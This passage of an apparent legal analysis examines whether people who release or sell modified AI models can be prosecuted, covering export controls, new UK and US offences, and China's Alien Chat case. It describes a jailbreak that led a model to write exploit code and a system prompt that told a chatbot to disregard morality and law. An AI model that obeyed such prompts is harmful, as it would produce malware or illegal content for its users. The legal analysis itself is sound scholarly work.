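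The fact that a release can't be undone is also weak evidence of what the releaser wanted. It is more relevant to recklessness, because a person about to do something permanent has more reason to check the risk first. Just Security discusses two American cases that show how hard such a charge would be. Marjorie Knoller kept walking two aggressive dogs through her apartment building after repeated warnings and about 30 incidents, until they killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of murder. Ford was charged with reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, on the theory that its executives knew of the defect, and a jury acquitted the company. A first-time releaser is closer to Ford, because few specific warnings come before a first upload. A releaser who posts an improved version after learning that the last one contributed to a death is closer to Knoller, although a prosecutor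 would still have to show that the releaser's act, and not only the user's, caused the death.

The harm argument therefore gives legislatures a good reason to consider making it an offence to publish the most dangerous models, but it is a weak basis for courts to treat everyone who uploads a model as if they were running a criminal service.

### How the distinction affects the three releases

The hobbyist published a file and did nothing more. No later conduct shows what the hobbyist knew or wanted, there are no fees to trace, and Galeotti's remarks about neutral tools would discourage a federal prosecutor. The hobbyist could easily lose this position. Suppose the fraudster complained in a chat group that the model wrote unconvincing fake bank messages, and the hobbyist posted a version that wrote better ones. That upload would be a new act, done for someone whose purpose was plain.

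The seller of the paid service is an operator in every respect. The seller can switch off the server or close an account, and so cannot argue, as Storm did, that the software was beyond their control. If police seize the seller's records of payments and conversations, those records would serve as evidence against the seller, as Hill's forum posts and Rodriguez's messages did against them in the Samourai case.

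The person who posted the specialised model probably created the greatest danger, yet benefits most from this distinction. They uploaded it once, anonymously, with no income, no customers and no way to take it back. Galeotti's statement would not help them, because the note posted with the weights is about as clear a sign of ill intent as a prosecutor could find. But ill intent is not a crime unless an offence covers the act, and the offences aimed at people who run services do not cover someone who uploaded a file and had no further involvement.

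## Do export controls reach published model weights?

Anyone can download a file from a public website, so a prosecutor might treat an upload as an export. Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software and information abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of items on the Munitions List, such as missiles and military technical data. The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Under either set of rules, an unlicensed transfer can itself be a crime, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone later misused the item. In the 1990s the government tried to apply these rules to encryption software that people could copy freely, but eventually gave up.

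### Encryption as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, strong encryption was on the Munitions List, so exporting it without a licence was a crime, even in an ordinary product. In *United States v. Martinez* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction over the unlicensed export of the Videocipher II, a device for scrambled satellite television. The defence argued that a consumer product did not belong on a list of weapons, but the court held that the choice belonged to the executive branch and that judges could not review it. If officials ever put modified models on such a list, arguing that a model was harmless would probably not help a defendant either.

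Philip Zimmermann's case is much closer to posting model weights. Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which spread across the internet in 1991 after an acquaintance posted it. Federal investigators began investigating a possible illegal export in 1993. In January 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not charge anyone over the posting, and declined to give reasons. American prosecutors do not appear to have convicted anyone, then or since, for publishing encryption software. The convictions from that period concerned devices and shipments, so there is almost no criminal case law on published software.

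The law on publication comes instead from three people who sued the government. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in it. Officials told him that he could export the book freely but needed a licence for a disk containing the same programs. In 1996 a trial judge upheld that distinction. He refused to review the disk's place on the export control list and held that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. The appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, without deciding whether the code was speech. PGP's supporters used the same distinction to export its code, shipping it as printed books that volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

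Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics when he asked to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. Officials told him he needed a licence, at first even for the paper that explained it. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another, so their code was speech. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the form that a machine runs.

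In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its rules, the court sent the case back, and a judge dismissed Bernstein's challenge to the new rules in 2003 without settling the speech question. The appeals court's opinion has not been binding precedent since 1999, though people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech.

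Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption controls from the State Department, again treated the printed and electronic versions differently. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it makes a computer do something. But the court held that the government may regulate code for what it does if the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict speech much more than necessary. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test. *Junger* is still binding in the Sixth Circuit's four states.

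Neither case would help a releaser as much as some people assume. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody reads billions of weights that way, so weights look more like object code, which the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to post encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where they had posted it. That made most of the dispute moot before any higher court resolved it.

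### What the law excludes now

The Export Administration Regulations do not cover "published" software and technology. Under section 734.7, software and technology are published once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting them on a public website is enough. The EU's dual-use regulation similarly exempts software and technology in the public domain, even if copyright restrictions remain.

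The regulations do not cover publicly available encryption source code, but a person who posts code with non-standard cryptography must still notify the government. Since 2020, the exclusion for publicly available material has also not applied to files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver, so posting them openly can require a licence. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for certain model weights without waiting for Congress, although the releaser would challenge it on free-speech grounds.

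A violation is a crime only if the person acts wilfully, knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Under *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a Supreme Court case about unlicensed gun sales, the accused need not know which law forbids it. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind Commerce's rules, sets a maximum penalty for individuals of twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Munitions List and sanctions statutes have the same maximums.

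The need to prove wilfulness is a serious obstacle to charging someone who releases model weights. A person who has read that published software is exempt, and honestly believes it, has not acted wilfully even if a court later disagrees. A warning from an official would change that, as it did in the two cases below.

### When sharing knowledge led to prison

John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control drones in flight. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project, and took some of it on a trip to China. A university official had warned him that export controls applied. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on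 the Munitions List. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

The students were in Tennessee, but export law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Roth could not rely on any exclusion for published information because the project data was restricted.

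Virgil Griffith worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network. The State Department refused him permission to travel to North Korea, but in 2019 he went anyway and spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. His lawyers argued that he had only repeated information that anyone could find online. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and Griffith pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions. He received 63 months in prison, which the judge later reduced to 56.

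Griffith's case is awkward for a releaser because the public availability of his information did not protect him. Sanctions law prohibits providing services to a sanctioned country, as well as sending it goods or secrets, and a talk prepared for a North Korean audience was a service. The exemption for informational materials generally covers material that already exists, not help tailored to a sanctioned customer. Posting weights for the whole world does much less for North Korea than Griffith did, but answering a North Korean official's questions about how to use them would be closer to his case.

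### A rule on weights that nobody enforced

The government wrote its first rule specifically about model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added an entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled items for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not cover published weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes this exclusion to the practical problem that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

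The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered modified models mainly to close a loophole for models produced abroad. The foreign-produced weights it controlled under entry 4E091 included versions that someone had trained further or compressed, so a person who obtained a controlled closed model could not escape the rule by altering it. The rule did not apply to someone who altered a published model and published the result.

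The Bureau also warned cloud companies that they risked aiding and abetting a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a model covered by 4E091 and the customer then exported the weights without a licence. This was a rare case of the government applying accomplice liability to AI weights in writing, but it concerned a known customer's illegal export rather than misuse by strangers.

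The deadline for complying with most of the rule was May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) recounts that two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced the 2025 rule.

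Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists what the Bureau deleted, including entry 4E091, the provision on foreign-produced weights, and the definition of "model weights". The replacement rules concern advanced chips and the data centres that rent out computing power. Older guides that describe weights as being on the control list are therefore out of date.

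### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even without a listed category, the Commerce Department briefly used export law to restrict two AI models in June 2026. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to June 12. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

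The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do both. A releaser would make this added-risk argument at trial. The government considered the jailbreak more serious. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable.

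Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. Officials can send one without publishing a rule or asking for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, to stop exports that might help with weapons of mass destruction, but had never sent one so broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered all foreign nationals, although the rule it relied on covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries.

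The controls lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The next day, Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5, and Sobhan (2026) reported the end of the restrictions in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A company called Legion Legaltech had sued over the order on June 23, but no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

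Anthropic's users see a model's answers but never its weights, and the legal debate about the order was mostly about whether such use over the internet counts as exporting the model. Rozenshtein doubts that it does, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. According to Harvard Law Review, the Bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a "release" of it.

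Rozenshtein calls model weights "the actual technology item itself" and the clearest fit for export control, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release. On that reasoning, a person who sends weights abroad has a weaker argument than Anthropic had that nothing was exported, but a much stronger argument that the weights are published. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published material, but that seems doubtful because nobody could download its models' weights. The exclusion almost perfectly fits a hobbyist whose file is free on a public website.

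### Could a releaser be charged?

Whether export controls apply depends mainly on how the weights reach other people. The table covers an American releasing a modified general-purpose model that contains no secret technical data.

| What the person does | Position under US export and sanctions law |
| --- | --- |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download and share | Not an export offence, because the weights are published |
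| Sends an unpublished copy to a friend in France | An export, but probably one that needs no licence |
| Sends an unpublished copy to someone in Iran or North Korea | Probably needs a licence, and a crime if the sender knows it is unlawful |
| Sells remote access to ordinary customers abroad | Probably not an export of the model |
| Sells remote access to a customer in a sanctioned country | Possibly a sanctions crime, because the seller provides a service |

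Since the repeal of 4E091, no control list entry covers model weights as such. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a licence, but certain destinations, recipients and uses still require one.

Export controls can put careful releasers in a worse position than careless ones. Suppose a releaser who worries about misuse checks who people are before letting them download the model, and forbids them to pass it on. The weights are then not available to the public without restriction, so they may not count as published, and approving a download by someone in Iran could be an illegal export. A releaser who lets anyone in the world download the file, including the same person in Iran, does not face this risk. Most people who want fewer dangerous releases would prefer the first releaser's behaviour.

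Commerce could also try sending a releaser an "is informed" letter. That might work against a known person who has announced a model but not yet posted it, because the weights are still unpublished. The person could no longer claim ignorance of the law and might be deterred even if the letter was legally weak. A letter would be useless against an anonymous releaser, because officials cannot notify them. It would also be of little use after the upload, when the weights are published and other people have copies.

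Many releasers are also outside the United States or start from models made elsewhere. American export law generally does not reach a person in another country who modifies a Chinese model there and posts it on a local website. But it covers items located in the United States, so it would reach an unpublished copy on an American platform's server.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that some in the administration suggested export controls on Chinese open models, but the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies campaigned against this and persuaded the government to hold back. The government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently also leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that such a ban could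 work because most people get weights from a few platforms or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

Both proposals target companies more than individuals, which seems right for export control law. Export controls are designed for transfers across a border to a foreign recipient, but a fraudster who downloads a modified model may live in the same city as the person who made it. An article in Just Security likewise criticizes controls on open models for doing little about domestic misuse.

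### Applying export law to the three releases

The hobbyist release is outside the Export Administration Regulations because the weights are free on a public website and the request that users obey the law does not restrict anyone from passing the file on. Even if a court disagreed, a prosecutor could not prove wilfulness, because the hobbyist posted under a long-standing username and apparently thought the release was lawful. Zimmermann's supporters could have said much the same of him, and he still spent three years under investigation.

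The seller of the paid service has not published anything, so the exclusion does not apply. But customers only send requests and receive answers, which is probably not an export. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item on the control list. Working code for breaking into computers might qualify in some cases, but scam messages would not. Sanctions are a more realistic risk. A seller who advertises on a criminal forum and takes payment in cryptocurrency may well acquire customers in sanctioned countries, and Griffith's case shows that providing a service there can lead to prison. The prosecutor would have to prove that the seller knew where such a customer was and knew that serving them was unlawful. If the seller also trained a private model for a foreign buyer, delivering the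 weights would be an export, though not necessarily one that needed a licence.

Export law should be best suited to controlling the release of the specialised model, since one of the law's purposes is to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Weights that hold dangerous biological knowledge are a realistic prospect. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that four leading AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. Yet publishing the weights probably takes them outside the Commerce Department's rules, while sending them privately to a foreign weapons programme would clearly be a crime if the sender knew it was unlawful.

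A prosecutor could turn to the Munitions List, which covers biological agents modified to cause more casualties and technical data about them. The State Department has taken the position that a person needs permission before putting such data on the internet for the first time. Prosecutors would have to show that the weights contained information needed to make the weapon and that this information was not already public. If the releaser trained the model on published papers, it would be very hard to prove that the information was not public, even if the model combined the papers in a useful way.

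Export controls could also reach the release through a Commerce rule that forbids Americans, and anyone in the United States, from supporting the development or production of biological weapons anywhere without a licence. The rule can apply even when the item involved is outside the regulations, so publication would not be a complete defence. But the support has to be something like a service that the person knows may assist such a weapons effort, and no court seems to have decided whether posting a file for strangers is enough. The anonymous account might suggest that the releaser knew the posting was illegal, but neither it nor the note would show that any weapons effort existed for the model to support.

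## Which laws already punish making or sharing an AI model?

A few recent laws deal with AI models directly, and nearly all the criminal ones concern sexual images. For other dangers, such as cyberattacks or weapons, legislators have mostly proposed civil penalties for large companies. A person who posts a text model that helps with fraud or biology probably commits none of the new offences, although a few proposals come close to covering this.

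### Britain's offence for image generators

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them. It can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which clearly covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

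Creating or possessing child sexual abuse images was already illegal in Britain, even if AI generated them, but the models used to make them were not illegal. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were training off-the-shelf models on many abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

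Section 72 does not specify a mental state for making or adapting a generator. The words "for use" suggest that the accused must have had that use in mind, but no court has interpreted them yet. For possession and supply, the accused has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. That could be hard to prove for a repackager who compresses and reposts hundreds of models without reading the descriptions.

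The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse images. The wording of the Act mostly supports this, because ordinary image models aren't made for that purpose. But the factsheet's assurance is not part of the Act, and some cases are harder. For example, someone might remove the filters from an image model so that it will draw nude adults, knowing that a few users will make abuse images with it. That knowledge isn't enough for a conviction if "for use" requires a purpose, but a court that read the phrase more loosely could convict.

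A hosting platform is not guilty if it did not know that a user's file was a generator and removed the file promptly once it did know. Company managers who consent to the offence, or connive at it, are guilty along with the company. British nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad, so they can still be guilty if they upload a model from Spain.

The Act gives defences to people who investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but it has no general defence for research. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that AI companies could not lawfully check whether their own models would produce abuse images, because a successful test might itself be a crime. The Act therefore lets a minister authorise particular people to run such tests and give them a defence by regulation. The power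 also covers extreme pornography, fake intimate images, and text such as advice on grooming children. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister will authorise testers only under rigorous conditions. An independent researcher without authorisation could still be prosecuted.

Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that spring, but on August 25 the official legislation site still listed section 72 as not in force, so prosecutors could not yet have charged anyone under it. The matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland were not in force either. Nor was section 77, which sets a maximum of ten years in prison for running, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. Once in force, section 77 could cover someone who runs a site for exchanging these models.

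### Nudification tools

A second British offence has been in force since June 29, 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people (often called a nudification tool). The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Possessing the tool is not an offence. The minister Sarah Jones told the House of Commons that a possession offence would add little to the other measures (transcript on Parallel Parliament).

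The test is very different from the one for abuse images. Someone supplies a tool "for use as a generator" if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. The releaser's own view does not decide the question. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on anyone who had not consented.

This offence probably comes closer than any other now in force to punishing the removal of safeguards. A releaser who strips the filters from an image model and advertises it with pictures of undressed celebrities would struggle on both points, because a reasonable person would take the pictures into account and the releaser has removed one of the steps that prevented misuse. A releaser who posts the same file for artists, without such advertising, has a much better chance, since fake intimate images are only one of the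 things the model can make.

The Home Office published its guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, only on October 15, 2026. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced any charges yet.

### The attempt to cover chatbots

Members of the House of Lords tried to extend the same bill beyond images. One amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces "tactics or target selection for, terrorist offences or real world violence". It also covered chatbots that threaten national security, encourage activity that threatens public safety, or have not been assessed for these risks. The subsections that create these offences did not require intent or knowledge on the supplier's part. Nearly any capable chatbot will produce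 some of this material for a user who tries hard enough, so the amendment could have criminalised most AI companies and everyone who posts an open-weight model.

On March 18, 2026, the Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government opposed them. Lord Hanson told the Lords in April that he shared the aim of protecting children, but that regulating chatbots under the Online Safety Act was more effective and enforceable (Parallel Parliament). Ofcom enforces the duties that Act puts on online services.

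Law firms give different accounts of whether the Act contains a chatbot offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* lists one among the Act's contents. RPC was still calling it a proposal in June, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a progress report followed by regulations within twelve months. RPC's account fits better with what ministers told Parliament, but anyone advising a client should check the text of the Act.

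### The European Union

The European Commission proposed a revised directive on child sexual abuse in 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a version that would also make it a crime to use AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse offences. The Budapest Convention uses the same phrase for hacking tools. In 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. A directive tells member states to change their own criminal law, so even after the EU adopts one, nobody can go to prison for the offence until a national parliament has passed it.

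The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Amendments that the Council and Parliament negotiated in 2026 extend the ban to AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images, with a planned start in December 2026. The penalty for a banned practice is an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not apply to banned practices.

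The bans apply to AI systems, so someone who releases only a model might still escape them. According to the Act's preamble, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Weights posted alone on a hosting platform may therefore not count as a system, although a website that runs them would.

### American states

Tennessee has the nearest American equivalent of the British offence for image generators. Since July 2025 it has been a felony there to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software "specifically designed" to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material, or to help create it. Producing the software carries the heaviest penalty. As in Britain, a person can be guilty even if nobody uses the software, but prosecutors in Tennessee must prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

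Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, imposes civil penalties. It forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes, so this rule does not cover a releaser who also had another aim. A broader provision forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm others or commit crimes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the person 60 days to fix the violation. A violation that cannot be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. The Act also protects a defendant when someone else uses their system in a forbidden way, which is the situation of most releasers.

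A Tennessee bill filed in December 2025 would have gone much further. As introduced, it made it a Class A felony, which in Tennessee means 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, or to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation. The bill was aimed at training and at text, and would have covered individuals. It also shows how badly such an offence can go wrong, since a hobbyist who taught a model to be a kind listener would have faced the same sentence range as someone who taught it to encourage murder.

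### Federal drafts

None of the main federal proposals would make it a crime for an individual to release a modified model. In November 2026, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks and incident reports for leading AI companies, civil penalties for violations, and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The sponsors did not mention modified versions or individuals who release models in the announcement. An emergency order might come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

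Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the main safety duties in the draft Great American AI Act would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. These developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that publishes weights might have to consider what other people could do after altering them, since that is foreseeable. The people who alter them would have no duties. The draft also sets penalties for some financial crimes committed with the help of AI, but these would apply to the fraudster.

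The draft could even remove some state offences. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use and deployment. A state felony for training a certain kind of model looks vulnerable, and one for distributing it less so.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the bill that deals most directly with modification. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, it would let injured people and attorneys general sue over defective AI systems, and would extend liability to deployers who substantially modify them. This seems to cover a seller who runs a modified model for customers, but someone who only posts a file may not be a deployer. The bill provides for damages and injunctions, not prison sentences.

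| Measure | What it covers | Sanction | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Up to five years in prison | Passed, but not in force on August 25, 2026 |
| UK, nudification tools | Making, adapting, supplying | Up to three years in prison | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Software specifically designed for child abuse images | Felony | In force since July 2025 |
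| Texas AI law | Among other things, systems made solely for illegal sexual images | Civil penalty | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act amendment | Systems for non-consensual intimate images and abuse images | Administrative fine | Planned start in December 2026 |
| EU child sexual abuse directive | Using AI systems primarily designed for abuse offences (Parliament's version) | Criminal, through national law | Proposal |
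| Tennessee, 2025 bill | Training an AI to encourage suicide or homicide, or to give emotional support | 15 to 60 years in prison | Bill, as introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective AI systems, including substantially modified ones | Civil damages | Bill |
| Great American AI Act, SAFE AI Act | Safety duties of leading developers | Civil penalties | Drafts |

### The Alien Chat case

The most instructive prosecution so far was in China, for an offence not specific to AI. Two people, whom newspapers call Wang and Li, created a companion chatbot called Alien Chat in 2023, which ran on an overseas AI model. Police detained them in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users and 24,000 paying ones (The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026)). Membership fees had brought in more than 3.63 million yuan, about $520,000, according to ComplexDiscovery.

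China charged two developers of an AI chat app with producing obscene material for profit under Article 363 of its Criminal Law. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, China Daily reported. The court also imposed fines, according to the OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026). Investigators had sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

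The two had not changed any weights. The court convicted them because of their system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before users type anything. Their prompt allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The court found that they wrote these instructions to get past the model's ethical limits. They reviewed only the descriptions of the chatbot's characters, not the chatbot's messages to users.

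On appeal, Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disputes that the instructions caused the obscene chats. He argues that the underlying model tended to write explicit text anyway, and that the instructions were meant to make conversations livelier. He wants experts to test whether the same prompts necessarily produce pornography. The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions, according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). The court was considering whether to appoint the experts itself, according to *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (MLex, 2026). No ruling appears to have followed.

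"Necessarily" seems the wrong standard. A prompt that raised the share of obscene chats from 2% to 29% would have made a large difference, even if no single chat was certain to be obscene. A better experiment would run the same conversations with and without the disputed instructions and compare the results, as an expert would compare a modified model with its parent. That may be impossible if the overseas company has since changed or withdrawn the model.

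Even if the instructions made no difference, the prosecution could argue that the two sold a service they knew was producing obscene text. China's rules on generative AI support this argument because they treat the provider of a service as the producer of its content. The conviction would then rest on a failure to filter, which was not enough to make the American companies in *Taamneh* and *Cox* liable.

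Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions why the people who supplied the tool should be criminals when prosecutors have not charged any users. The lawyer Xu Hao replies that the chats may look private but the platform is open to the public. Yan's objection is good if Wang and Li were accomplices. The court avoided it by treating them as the producers of the material. That is easier to do with an operator than with someone who posts weights for others to run.

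### Why lawmakers began with images

In both Britain and China, the AI's output was already illegal, whatever anyone did with it afterwards. A legislature can take its definition of an illegal image from existing law. It doesn't have to decide how much more the model provides than a web search, because the harm is visible in each picture. A model trained on abuse images has no lawful use apart from investigation and testing, which a short list of exemptions can cover.

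Little of this applies to malware. Working attack code is usually legal to write and keep, and security testers do both for a living. Code written by a model is not illegal until someone uses it on a system without permission. A law that treated malware-writing models like abuse-image generators would therefore have to exempt a large part of the security industry or require proof of intent, as the older tool offences mostly do.

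In Britain, Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, with a maximum sentence of fifteen years. A model's instructions for making a bomb could therefore be illegal to save, just as an abuse image is. The British offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" also covers written advice, and the 2026 Act extends it to advice on making abuse images with AI. Parliament could define a weapons model as one that someone has adapted to produce the kind of information Section 58 covers. American law has no general equivalent, and most technical information about weapons is legal to own there.

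Even in Britain the comparison has limits. A biology textbook contains facts that would help a terrorist, so a good science model will produce some of the same text as a weapons model. A court also can't tell whether weapons instructions work just by reading them, whereas it can judge an image by looking at it. The better argument for an offence covering weapons models is that one successful attack could kill thousands of people, which may justify punishing suppliers at an earlier stage than for most other crimes. This argument holds whether or not the text is illegal, but only for a few kinds of weapon.

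### What the new laws mean for the three releases

The hobbyist has committed none of these offences, because the model produces text and nobody made it to generate abuse images. Releasing an image model would be legally riskier. In Britain, the nudification offence would then depend on how a reasonable person would understand the release. A page describing the model as suitable for research and fiction would help the hobbyist, unless the sample pictures suggested a different purpose.

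Of the people prosecuted so far, Wang and Li most resemble the seller of the paid service, who runs the model, sets it up to ignore its limits and charges a monthly fee. But scam messages and malware are not obscene material, so a prosecutor could copy only the method of proof from their case, presenting the seller's instructions to the model and a sample of customers' conversations. In Texas, the attorney general could argue that the service encourages people to commit crimes. The seller would answer that the customers had already decided to commit them, and that the Act excuses a defendant when somebody else misuses the system.

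No offence in force covers the specialised model. The federal drafts do not cover it either, because its maker is not a large company. The chatbot amendment in the Lords might have covered it if a court accepted that a file of weights is a chatbot, but it would have covered the hobbyist's model almost as easily. Texas could try a civil claim based on the note posted with the weights, which comes close to encouraging people to harm others. If investigators identified the releaser, however, they would presumably want a more serious charge.

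## What free-speech law allows a state to punish

A more serious charge for releasing the specialised model may already exist. 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a federal crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the information in a violent crime. Because the statute punishes distributing information, a releaser could object that the charge violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A releaser could raise the same objection to almost any new offence, and a judge who agreed could dismiss the charge or strike down the law.

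An American court would first decide whether publishing model weights is speech. If it is, the government's burden in justifying the law depends on whether the law targets what the weights express or what they do. Separate rules remove protection from some speech that helps people commit crimes.

### Files that do something

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS in 1999. It unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under the copy-protection law. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order barring him from posting the program or knowingly linking to other sites that had it.

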